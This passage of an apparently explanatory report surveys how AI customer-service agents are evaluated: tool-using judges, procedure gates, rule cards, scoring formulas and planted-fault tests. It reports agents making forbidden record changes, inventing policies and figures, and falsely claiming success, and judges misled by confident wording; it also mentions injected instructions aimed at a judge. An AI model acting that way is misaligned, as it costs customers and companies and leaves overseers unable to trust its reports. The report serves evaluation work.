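| File system | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 | 75.7 |
| Database | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 | 76.1 |
| Word | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 | 72.1 |
| Excel | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 | 74.3 |
| **Average** | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 75.1 |

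Tools raised each model's average by about 13 points. This is good evidence that the investigation helped, because the comparison holds the model constant. Shi and colleagues make the stronger claim that their tool-using judges consistently beat the best judges that only read. Their figures support this for the DeepSeek judge's average, but Gemini 3 Pro without tools scored higher than GPT-5 mini with them. Choosing a stronger model can therefore improve scores as much as giving a weaker one access to the evidence.

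The largest gains were in office software. When GPT-5 mini could only read, it rejected 14 of the 21 successful PowerPoint runs, but with tools it rejected only 6. A log of clicks and keystrokes doesn't show clearly what the finished slide looks like, so without tools the judge probably lacked the evidence to accept good work.

The gains were much smaller on database runs, which are the closest to customer service. GPT-5 mini improved by 1.8 points, which is within the variation between runs, and DeepSeek by 6.4. The F1 scores also make the judges look better than they are. The published error rates imply that 47 of the 100 database runs were successful, so a judge that accepted every run without reading it would score 64. DeepSeek scored 66 when it could only read the runs. In that condition it accepted 37 of the 53 failed runs on average, and with tools it still accepted 30, more than half.

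### The cost of investigating, and judges that fail

An investigating judge makes several model calls and tool calls, while an ordinary judge may make only one call. Shi and colleagues limited their main comparison to two tool-using judges because of the expense. For the office tasks, they also had to run a separate cloud machine for every trajectory. Allowing the judge more turns improved its accuracy, so a team that limits turns to save money gives up some of that improvement. Increasing the reasoning effort helped less consistently. GPT-5 mini's average rose from 72.4 at low effort to 76.0 at medium, then fell to 73.8 at high.

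A judge with tools can make the same mistakes as the agent it evaluates. It can skip a necessary call, choose the wrong tool or misunderstand the result. If a lookup times out, the judge may conclude that the record doesn't exist and reject a correct episode. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that unstable network connections can affect their results for web search.

But most of the errors they analysed had a different cause. On database runs, 48.5% of the DeepSeek judge's errors came from misinterpreting a tool's output and 42.4% from faulty reasoning about correct evidence. Missing or incorrect tool calls accounted for only about 9%. In one file task, the agent had to move every file with duplicate contents to a new folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge found these copies and considered the correct reading of the instruction, then accepted the agent's looser reading as "defensible".

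In another case, an agent had to find a mathematics paper and rename it `answer.html`, but it read 51 files and renamed none of them. The judge searched for `answer.html`, didn't find it and wrote that the agent had not created it, but the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of room before giving its final answer, or that the software around the judge extracted the wrong part of its output.

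Tools can make a judge worse. When Shi and colleagues tested four more models on three types of task, tools improved 11 of the 12 results, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file-system tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7. The harness also mattered. On broad web search, GPT-5 mini scored 60.8 by reading alone, 65.9 with tools in the main harness, and 51.1 with tools in another harness.

A more elaborate procedure also doesn't help much when there is nothing to look up. You et al. compared five investigating judges with three ordinary ones on collections of answer pairs, where the judge has to pick the better answer. On RM-Bench, one of these collections, the best investigating judge scored 83.7% and the ordinary judges 70.4% to 73.9%, but the other four investigating judges scored between 50.2% and 66.9%. These collections contain no customer records or other changing state, so the results provide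 little evidence about the value of checking a database, but they suggest that extra steps alone don't make a judge more accurate.

A judge with access to real systems also poses risks that a judge that only reads the conversation doesn't. A customer's message could contain instructions aimed at the judge, and a judge with permission to issue refunds might act on them. You et al. recommend limits on what the judge's tools can do, explicit rules for when to stop, and a way to refer cases it can't settle to someone else. For customer service, the simplest limit is to give the judge read-only access.

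If the judge may decline to give a verdict, for example after a failed lookup, You and colleagues advise reporting the share of cases it decided alongside its accuracy. Otherwise a judge could look accurate by deciding only the easy ones. The company also needs a copy of the relevant records from the end of the conversation. A customer may change a booking again an hour later, and a judge that queries the live database the next day could blame the agent for that change.

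## Requiring both a correct result and a correct procedure

Evaluators who use gates pass an episode only if both the result and the procedure were correct. An episode with an unauthorised refund fails, however clear, fast or polite the agent was.

Their best argument is that good marks on one criterion don't help the person harmed by a failure on another. A pleasant tone benefits the caller, but an unauthorised refund costs the company money, and disclosing an address harms a customer who isn't in the conversation. Some failures are also permanent. Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) point out in *BABA-Bench* that an agent acting for a patient can't take back medical records it has released to the wrong party.

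### Comparing what the agent read, said and did

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, applied a gate to the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, describes each episode along four axes:

- Utility is whether the agent completed the task, according to the benchmark's own test.
- Efficiency covers the time, turns, tokens and tool calls the agent needed, and whether any calls were redundant.
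- Interaction quality covers the agent's tone, whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions, and how much effort it demanded from them.
- Procedural integrity is whether the agent followed the policy and gave a true account of the rules, the records and its own actions.

The integrity axis has four checks. Each compares two things that should agree, and the failures below come from real episodes.

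| Check | What it compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The rules and the agent's actions | Changing a flight's destination, which the policy forbids |
| Policy faithfulness | The rules and what the agent said about them | Inventing a 48-hour window for free cancellation |
| Execution consistency | What the agent said it would do or had done, and its tool calls | Agreeing to transfer the customer and never doing so |
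| Data faithfulness | Tool results and what the agent said about them | Quoting a total of $282 when the tool results imply $542 |

In one episode, a customer complains about a delayed flight and claims to be a Gold member. The agent looks up her profile, which lists her membership as "regular", but transfers her to a human colleague with a summary that calls her a Gold member. τ-bench gives full marks because the agent made the lookup and left the database unchanged. The data-faithfulness check fails the episode, since the colleague could rely on the summary and grant compensation she isn't entitled to.

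The gate multiplies the benchmark's verdict by the four integrity checks and two checks of interaction quality:

U′ = U · I_pc · I_pf · I_ec · I_df · I_intent · I_qf.

Each factor is 1 or 0. U is the original verdict, the next four factors are the integrity checks in the order of the table, I_intent is whether the agent respected the customer's wishes, and I_qf is whether it answered their questions. Efficiency is not part of the gate, so a slow agent can still pass.

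GPT-5 was the judge for all six checks and was given the policy, the expected result and the whole trajectory. Each of the three agents ran every task four times.

| Domain and agent | Success | Gated success | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
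| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

The share of the benchmark's reported successes that included at least one violation ranged from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral. On the retail tasks, Mistral beat Kimi by 7 points under the original score but lost by 11 under the gated score. In each domain, no agent completed more than 24% of the tasks correctly and without a violation in all four trials.

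Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 94% to 95% of them for each agent. Removing the mistaken flags lowers GPT-5's share of concealed violations only slightly, from about 27% to 25%. This is good evidence that most of the flagged violations were real. Because the review covered only flagged successes, it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

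The review also doesn't show that the violations were serious. The gate fails an agent that cancels a flight for an ineligible reason, but it also fails one that says basic economy tickets can't be modified without mentioning the exception for cabin upgrades. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest weighting violations by risk.

### Changing a record without checking first

A program can detect some procedural faults without a judge. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) searched for agents that changed a record without first looking up the facts the policy depends on. In their main example, which resembles the lucky cancellation described earlier, a customer says they made the booking that morning, and the agent cancels it without checking the date.

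Their detector works as follows:

1. IBM's ToolGuard software converts the written policy into small programs, each of which decides whether the policy allows a particular change.
2. For every change in a trajectory, the detector runs the relevant program and notes which lookups it needs, such as the booking details.
3. It searches the earlier part of the trajectory for that lookup, or for another that would have supplied the same fact.
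4. If it finds neither, it reports a near miss.

Rabinovich and colleagues tested six models on a corrected version of the τ²-bench airline tasks. Of the runs in which an agent called a tool that changes records, 8% to 17% ended in the correct state even though the agent had skipped a necessary lookup. Most often in these cases, the agent moved a customer to a new flight without checking that the flight's status was "available".

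These rates are lower than those of Cao and colleagues partly because the detector looks for only one kind of fault. Rates also depend on whether whole runs or individual tool calls are counted. *PolicyGuide* (2026) applied a similar test to individual calls. In a standard agent's successful runs, 25.4% of the calls that changed airline records and 47.6% of those that changed retail records lacked a required lookup.

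A rule check can also raise false alarms. Rabinovich and colleagues had two language models each write a program to search the trajectory. The GPT-5.1-Codex version failed to detect some lookups that the agents had made, so it reported near misses in 17% to 20% of runs, more than double the 7% that a human annotator found. The Claude Sonnet 4 version matched the annotator exactly.

### Turning regulations into checks

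The law requires some procedures, so a company can't relax them to suit its agent. *CXBench* encodes such requirements as 53 rule cards covering banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Each card cites a source and specifies when the rule applies, the behaviour it requires, the evidence to look for in the trajectory and the criterion for a pass.

One card comes from Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments. If a customer reports an error orally and the bank requires written confirmation, the bank must tell the customer so and give the address where it should be sent. The evidence is a message containing this information, and the criterion is that the message comes before the agent asks the customer to confirm the draft dispute. The regulation requires the disclosure when the customer gives notice, but the benchmark's designers chose the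 confirmation request as a deadline they could observe.

A hybrid grader then applies the cards. A program checks matters such as the order of events and whether the submitted details match those the customer confirmed. A judge handles requirements that need interpretation, such as not making misleading promises. The verdicts combine as follows, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

r_process = r_rule ∧ r_judge

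r_success = r_outcome ∧ r_process

r_false-pass = r_outcome ∧ ¬r_process

The process verdict has two parts. The program's part fails if any applicable rule fails, and the judge's part fails if the judge finds any breach, even one it labels minor.

Seven models each attempted 120 tasks, 840 runs in all. The outcome was correct in 582 runs (69.3%), but only 116 (13.8%) passed on both outcome and process. The other 466 runs with a correct outcome were false passes, meaning they failed on process. The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3% of runs had a correct outcome and 5.7% passed on both.

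The judge alone caught 329 of the false passes, the program alone caught 38, and both caught the remaining 99. The grader accepted 116 runs. It would have accepted 445 without the judge and 154 without the program.

Requiring both a correct outcome and a correct procedure also separated models with the same outcome score. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both had a correct outcome in 77.5% of runs, but GLM met both requirements in 21.7% of runs and DeepSeek in 13.3%. Only six of the 21 pairs of models showed a statistically significant difference, so the exact ranking is much less certain than the overall gap between outcome and process.

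### How accurate are the judge and the rules?

Most of the false passes depend on the judge's verdicts, so the judge's accuracy matters. The designers compared its verdicts with those of a software engineering expert on 120 trajectories, all from GPT-5.4 mini.

| | Judge passed the procedure | Judge failed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert passed it** | 23 | 4 |
| **Expert failed it** | 10 | 83 |

The judge agreed with the expert on 106 of the 120 runs, an accuracy of 88.3%. Marking every run as a failure would have scored 77.5%, only 10.8 percentage points lower. The designers had also used these runs to refine the judge, so its accuracy on new ones may be lower.

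The expert agreed with 23 of the 33 passes the judge gave for procedure, a precision of 69.7%, and with 83 of its 87 fails. The judge was therefore too lenient more often than too strict, so the 13.8% success rate may be too high. But the judge also rejected 4 of the 27 runs that the expert accepted, an error that matters more as agents improve and more of their runs are correct.

A poorly fitting rule can distort the score far more than these errors. In the standard version of the test, the agent drafts a request, the customer confirms it and the harness submits it. In another version, the agent submits the request itself. GPT-5.4 got both the result and the procedure right in 20.83% of runs in the standard version and 0.83% in the other. This drop looks like strong evidence against letting agents submit requests.

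However, the grader still applied the rules written for the standard version, including a ban on direct submission, so it failed the agent for using a tool that the test had provided. When the designers removed the checks specific to the submission method and rescored the same trajectories, the result rose from 0.83% to 18.33%. The remaining 2.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The main results are less fragile. The designers removed, one at a time, each programmed rule that agents had failed at least once, and checked the effect on six of the seven models. Only three removals added any passes, and the largest change took one model from 18 passes to 24. The rule behind that change required agents to read an insurance policy's summary before checking whether the caller had authority to report a claim. This order came from an institution's workflow, not the cited regulations,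 so an agent that failed the rule had not necessarily broken the law.

Rules about order are especially likely to reject valid alternatives. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a rule that required a fixed sequence of tools caught all 50 episodes with a deliberately inserted wrong tool, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent episodes that had passed the other eight rules. Some of those 27 may have contained real faults, but the rule can't distinguish a fault from a different valid route.

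### A gate without a judge

Vasudevan and colleagues avoid a judge's errors by having a program do all the grading. Their test has 47 simulated cases, built from real ones, in which an agent arranges care for a patient by dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers. The program checks each action when the agent takes it. To pass, the agent must reach every required outcome, have permission for each protected action, confirm the facts it relies on and avoid all prohibited actions. A language model translates the agent's written requests into operations but does no grading.

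Across 14 models, 921 of 1,974 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of these (28%) broke a procedural rule. In 164 of the 254 the agent lacked a necessary permission, in 126 it acted or wrote without evidence, and in 88 it did something prohibited. Some runs fall into more than one group. Judged by outcomes alone, Claude Opus 5 was clearly ahead of Grok 4.6, reaching the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs against 66.0%, but both passed the full gate, which also checks procedure, in 52.5%.

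These results show that the gap between outcome and procedure doesn't depend on an unreliable judge. They also suggest that the gate isn't impossibly strict. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case, the models' pass rates rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and from 44.0% to 97.2%. On those routes, the gate wrongly rejected at most 2.8% of the second model's runs. It may wrongly reject more runs when an agent finds a valid route that the designers didn't anticipate.

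This reliability requires a narrower test. The grade excludes the cases' 134 other rules of conduct, which need a judgment about the conversation.

### What a gate costs

Suppose an evaluator applies eight checks, each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An agent passes seven but fails the other by issuing an unauthorised refund. The average is 7/8 = 0.875, which many readers would take for a good result, but the gate gives 0.

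Raising the pass mark doesn't solve the problem. With a pass mark of 0.9, the agent that issued the unauthorised refund would fail, but so would an agent whose only fault was a long-winded reply. With a pass mark of 0.8, both would pass. A gate on all eight checks would fail both, so the evaluator still has to decide which checks to gate.

As noted earlier, each added check is another chance to reject a correct run. If the eight checks each wrongly fail 2% of correct runs independently, the gate rejects

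1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15%

of correct runs. If all the checks failed the same runs, the gate would reject only 2%. The real figure depends on how much the errors overlap.

Requiring repeated success compounds the problem. If errors are independent, an agent that never makes a mistake would pass all four trials only 0.98³² ≈ 52% of the time. Cao and colleagues' gate has six judged checks, so the same error rate would give a perfect agent a pass^4 of about 62%. It would reduce GPT-5's retail pass^4 from 58% to about 36%, but the gated figure was 24%. Judge errors at that rate could therefore explain much, but not all, of the fall.

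A company that can't tolerate unauthorised payments may accept some false fails to catch them. That trade-off makes less sense for a check on tone, where a missed fault does little harm and careful judges may disagree.

### Between the average and the minimum

The generalised power mean offers a range of rules between an average and a gate. For n positive scores x₁ to xₙ, it is

M_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p),

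where p controls the strictness. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and as p approaches −∞ the result approaches the lowest score. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so mathematicians use its limit, the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores.

The table shows the effect on eight checks when seven score 1 and the last scores either 0 or 0.2. The zeros for negative p are also limits, since 0 raised to a negative power is undefined.

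| p | Type of mean | Last score is 0 | Last score is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 0.875 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | | 0.766 | 0.867 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0 | 0.818 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0 | 0.667 |
| −2 | | 0 | 0.500 |
| −5 | | 0 | 0.303 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0 | 0.200 |

When every check is pass or fail, the power mean acts as a gate at any p of 0 or below, so one failed check makes the whole score zero. The exact value of p within that range matters only when checks give partial credit.

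*Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (Meshkov, 2026) lets developers adjust p. The strictest setting is p = −8, the middle setting takes the average, and the most lenient, p = 12.25, nearly takes the best score. To avoid dividing by zero, the software replaces a score of 0 with one billionth. This works at the strict end, but at p = 0 it gives the first example in the table a score of 0.075 instead of 0, before a further penalty for failed checks.

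Changing the strictness setting made little difference to agreement with people. On news summaries, the rank correlation between Meshkov's scores and human ratings of faithfulness ranged from 0.642 at the strictest setting tested to 0.667 at the most lenient, where 1 would mean the same order. On dialogue replies, it ranged from 0.153 to 0.173. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) similarly reports that, with a rubric's criteria and their verdicts held fixed, changing how they were weighted and grouped did not consistently improve accuracy.

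Both results suggest that evaluators should spend more effort on choosing good criteria than on tuning the formula. They are weaker evidence about gates for agents, because Meshkov's test used texts rather than agents' actions and so included no violations such as issuing a forbidden refund. Rank correlation also ignores the level of the scores, so it does not show when a stricter formula pushes many episodes below a pass mark without changing their order.

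The large drops in the agent studies don't isolate the effect of the formula either. When success in *CXBench* falls from 69.3% to 13.8%, the grading has changed in two ways at once. It now includes procedure, and it doesn't let a good score on either procedure or result offset a bad score on the other.

### Choosing which failures are decisive

A compromise is to average most criteria and let only critical ones cap the result. *Willful Disobedience* uses the formula

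S = min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores),

with weights of 3 for critical criteria, 2 for important ones and 1 for the rest. An agent that scores 20 out of 100 on a critical criterion can't receive more than 20 overall, however well it does elsewhere. Unlike a strict gate, the cap still distinguishes a partial failure from a complete one.

The result depends on which criteria are critical. In one airline episode, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings but made a few stylistic slips, such as remarking that the itinerary now made more sense. The style criterion was critical, so its score of 85 capped the episode's score at 85. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect τ²-bench scores, 48 contained at least one violation, often the message-format breach described earlier.

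Averaging can also penalize one mistake twice when criteria overlap. For example, sending a message and a tool call together might break both a formatting rule and a workflow rule. A gate avoids this because a second failure can't lower a score that is already zero.

Which failures count as disqualifying can determine whether a company uses an agent at all. *READY or Not* (2026) studied business agents that pass some cases to human reviewers. The agents' success rates fell by 4.5 to 13.1 points when success required no disqualifying procedural defects as well as a correct result. At one setting, the share of cases needing review rose from about 38% to 100% for two Gemini Flash systems, which leaves no reason to deploy them.

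If the evaluator doesn't specify how to resolve conflicts between criteria, the judge will resolve them without reporting how. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a case where one response wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another, although both sets fit the written rubric. Six open models judged 1,345 conflicts of this kind and, depending on the model, picked a winner that the rubric didn't support in 9% to 81% of them. A bank could prevent this by stating in its rubric that any unauthorised payment fails the episode, and that tone can affect the score only if the agent made no such payment.

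## What a judge must see to notice a fault

Gates and averages are only as good as the verdicts they combine. A company that monitors live conversations has no goal states to check against, so it often relies on a judge that reads the transcript. This works only if the judge would usually reach the same verdict as a final-state check.

### The same episodes scored four ways

Im tested this on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, in the study that recorded the cancelled booking. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, each attempted 90 tasks three times under each of four software set-ups, for a total of 2,160 episodes. Four evaluators scored every episode. Three had also assessed the cancelled booking: the benchmark's own check (which Im calls native scoring), the judge, and the rule check for missing or unwanted changes. The fourth, the policy-aware judge, used the same model as the judge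 but was also given the policy document.

The judge in this main comparison was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. Im had it judge each episode twice, and it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 that native scoring passed.

Native scoring also makes mistakes, so Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict or the answer key. They recorded whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the records or leave them alone. They then settled their disagreements case by case.

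The table compares the evaluators' and annotators' judgments of whether the agent handled the request correctly. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 episodes, and each figure is a share of that total.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Rule check | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| Policy-aware judge | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
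| Judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |

This judge agreed with the annotators barely more often than an evaluator that passed every episode, which would have agreed with them 56.8% of the time.

In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent changed a record that it should have left alone. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. Im had shortened long transcripts to fit a limit, which might have removed the relevant lines. With the full transcripts, the judge still passed 10 of the episodes without the policy and all 11 with it.

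The rule check caught all 11, unsurprisingly, because Im counted an episode among the 11 only if it contained a change that the task didn't call for, which is exactly what the rule check looks for. It caught only 24 of the 53 episodes in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about the records. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

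The rule check also had an advantage, because the answer key showed that the task called for no change. A company can supply this fact for some types of request, such as a question about opening hours. But whether a cancellation is allowed depends on the booking date, the fare and the reason, and the company wanted the judge to work that out.

### A stronger judge, with and without the policy

Im repeated the test on the 120 labelled episodes with two stronger models and complete transcripts. The last column covers the 55 episodes that the annotators found correct in all three respects.

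| Judge | Agreement on the request | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol came within three points of the rule check, a gap that chance could explain, but it was still significantly less accurate than native scoring. The low agreement in the main comparison therefore reflects both the weakness of GPT-4.1 mini and the limits of reading a transcript.

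With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change, but it also failed nearly three quarters of the correct episodes.

Some of those 40 rejections may be defensible, because the annotators also found policy compliance hard to judge. They first agreed on 65% of the episodes, with a Cohen's κ of 0.32. They then adopted a narrower standard, under which an episode complies if its final state does, even if the agent made and corrected a mistake along the way. When they relabelled the episodes, agreement rose to 74.2%, but κ was 0.31, because both answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5.6 Sol may have rejected some episodes for procedural breaches that do not count under this standard. Cao and colleagues found such breaches to be common on a similar test.

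Answering "compliant" every time would have matched the final policy compliance labels 68.8% of the time, and no evaluator in the main comparison did better. People who had read the same policy disagreed so much that these labels can't precisely measure any judge's accuracy.

### When the software leaves out a fact

A judge can know the rule and still reach the wrong verdict if it lacks a fact it needs. This happened in three of the four software set-ups, in which Im had a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini check each change before the tool made it. Without this safeguard, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of episodes (19.3% in the airline tasks and 0.8% in retail). Adding it didn't reduce this rate significantly and may have made the retail results worse.

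The checking model had the policy, but the software gave it only the 20 most recent messages and the first 800 characters of each. In one retail episode, the agent drafted a change to an order, which the policy allowed because the order was still pending. The pending status began at character 950 of a 1,304-character tool result, so the checking model never received it and rejected the change five times. The software then ended the episode. In another episode, the software dropped the messages in which the customer had confirmed their identity, and the checking model rejected a valid cancellation and return.

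Such cuts were more common in retail, where 59.4% of tool results exceeded 800 characters, compared with 27.5% in the airline tasks. Im didn't measure how many of the worse results the cuts caused. A team can check for the problem by printing exactly what its judge receives and seeing whether a person could reach the right verdict from it.

### Planting one fault in a correct run

Human labels are slow to produce, and labelers disagree. Fault injection avoids both problems, because a researcher who puts a known error into a correct run knows the right verdict in advance. Hadi Mohammadi used this method in *trajectory-judge*, which simulates a refund desk with seven tools. A fixed script handles every case correctly. A program then copies a correct run, changes one step and replays the rest, so the tool results match the altered call.

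This produced 400 runs: 100 correct ones and 50 for each of six faults.

| Fault | What the agent does | Does the reply change? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the refund policy | No |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product code that it made up | No |
| Skipped check | Issues a refund without checking eligibility | No |
| Ignored result | Refunds the full price when the tool authorised less | No |
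| Early stop | Stops before issuing a refund or passing the case on | Yes |
| Invented promise | Adds a claim to the reply that nothing in the record supports | Yes |

The usual measure of a judge in such a test is its recall, here the share of faulty runs that it flags. Recall gives credit to a judge that flags everything. Mohammadi therefore also compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from. Paired discrimination is how often a judge flags faulty runs, minus how often it flags the same runs without the fault. For n such pairs,

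Δ = (1/n) · Σ [J(faulty run) − J(original run)],

where J is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect judge scores +1. A judge that flags every run scores 0, as does one that flags none.

Here are the results for four of the five evaluators. The fifth took a majority vote over three runs of the 14B judge that checked each step.

| Evaluator | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
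|---|---|---|---|
| Program with eight rules | 66.7% | 0% | +0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, shown only the request and reply | 61.3% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, told to check each step | 85.7% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check each step | 99.0% | 100% | −0.01 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the highest recall of these evaluators, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs and was useless for telling good runs from bad ones. Both models are small, so their scores are a poor guide to what current large models can do. The experiment is more useful for showing how a test can overrate a judge.

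### Credit for faults the judge could not see

Four of the six faults leave the agent's reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge had no way to detect them. It still flagged 34% of the runs with a wrong tool, 34% with an invented argument, 74% with a skipped check and 76% with an ignored result.

The judge was flagging the replies themselves. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, for example, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the agent passed the case on because the refund window had closed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. The program could plant a skipped check only where a refund was due, and an ignored result only where a restocking fee reduced the refund, so both faults were in cases whose replies the judge often flagged anyway. The program could plant a wrong tool in any type of case, which is why recall for that fault was lower.

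Paired discrimination removes this false credit. If the judge flags 76% of the faulty runs and 76% of the matching originals, the result is 0.76 − 0.76 = 0. Paired discrimination was zero for all four faults.

When Mohammadi later ran the reply-only test on a newer version of the software that serves the model, recall on these four faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. The judge couldn't detect these faults in either run, but anyone comparing only the recall figures would have concluded that it had become much worse.

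Separating serious faults from minor ones doesn't fix the measure either. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to the wrong outcome, but its paired discrimination on them was only +0.39. It flagged 45% of the other faults, with a paired discrimination of only +0.05.

### What the judge sees and what it is asked

The two 14B judges differed in both input and instructions, so the main results can't show which mattered more. After publishing the predictions, Mohammadi ran a further experiment that varied input and instructions separately. The table gives the paired discrimination for the four faults that leave the reply unchanged.

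| | Asked whether the reply is right | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| **Shown only the request and reply** | 0 | About 0 |
| **Shown every step** | +0.69 | +1.00 |

No instruction helped a judge that couldn't see the agent's steps, but the instruction made a difference once the steps were visible. When the judge saw every step but was asked to assess the reply, it caught all 100 skipped checks and wrong refund amounts, 32 of 50 invented arguments and only 6 of 50 wrong tools. A developer who shows a judge every step but asks only whether the agent helped the customer may miss procedural faults that the judge could have found.

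Even the judge that checked each step missed most invented promises. It had flagged none of the 50 original runs, and it flagged only 9 after the program added a promise to each. The program drew these promises from four sentences. The judge caught the one about a 10-euro voucher all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. One of those three was "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared in the record. In one such run, the judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure correctly, and gave its verdict a confidence of 0.92.

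The judge had everything it needed to catch these promises. Its prompt included the rule that a reply may assert only what the tool results support, and listed unsupported claims as a type of fault. In 39 of its 41 misses it discussed the reply, and in 11 it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. A separate question about false claims, like the one in Laskar and colleagues' rubric, might help by making the judge compare each claim with the tool results, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

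The judge was better at locating faults than at classifying them. For the five fault types that consist of a wrong step, it identified the exact step in all 209 runs it flagged. Across all six types, it misclassified 74 of the 257 faults it detected. For example, it labeled 35 of the 50 invented arguments as wrong tool choices. That label is reasonable, because the agent was looking up the policy for a product that doesn't exist.

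Planted faults can also differ from the ones agents make on their own. Mohammadi let Qwen2.5 14B act as the agent in 60 episodes. Programs found faults in 13 of them, and in each the agent had stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these 13 and 18 of the 47 episodes in which the programs found no fault. The judge that checked each step flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. In the seven faulty episodes it passed, the agent had looked up the order and then written as though it had resolved the case. The judge with more information raised fewer false alarms but missed more faults in this test, which had few episodes and used the same model as agent and judge.

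### False alarms when faults are rare

Three quarters of the runs in Mohammadi's test were faulty. A working service would hope for far fewer, and this changes what a flag is worth. Let p be the share of conversations that contain a fault, r the share of faulty ones that the judge flags, and f the share of correct ones that it flags. The probability that a flag is right is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

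Suppose a company runs the reply-only judge on 1,000 conversations, of which 50 (5%) are faulty. The judge flags 61.3% of the faulty conversations, or about 31, and 33% of the 950 correct ones, or about 314. About 9% of its 345 flags are right. Staff would have to read about 11 flagged conversations to find one fault, compared with 20 chosen at random.

The judge that checked each step raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, so by the same formula all its flags would be right. But 100 runs are too few to rely on, because they are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, at which only 55% of its flags would be right. A team that plans to monitor live conversations therefore needs to test its judge on many correct ones. The accuracy of *CXBench*'s judge was also measured mostly on faulty runs, so it doesn't transfer to a service in which most conversations go well.

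### Agents that claim success

The invented promises were artificial, but agents often make false claims of the same kind. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that tell the customer they have done something when the database shows they haven't, using 9,876 runs by eight model families from the public τ²-bench leaderboard. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (36%) ended in a false claim of success. A program found these by searching the last message for phrases such as "has been processed", and its labels matched manual labels 91.5% of the time in a check of 200 failed runs.

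False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. The telecom customer can check whether their own phone works, which may make a false claim harder to sustain. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because the domains differ in other ways too.

Advani then tested how well five models could distinguish false claims of success from true ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 0.64. The other judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, so stronger models might do better.

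Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved that score after Advani deleted the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 with the message in place, and 0.63 when it also received the full task specification, which the agent never had. The gain from deleting the message is small, but another comparison also suggests that confident wording misled the judges. Among failed runs, the judges penalised honesty by giving higher failure scores to agents that admitted they couldn't finish than to agents that falsely claimed they had.

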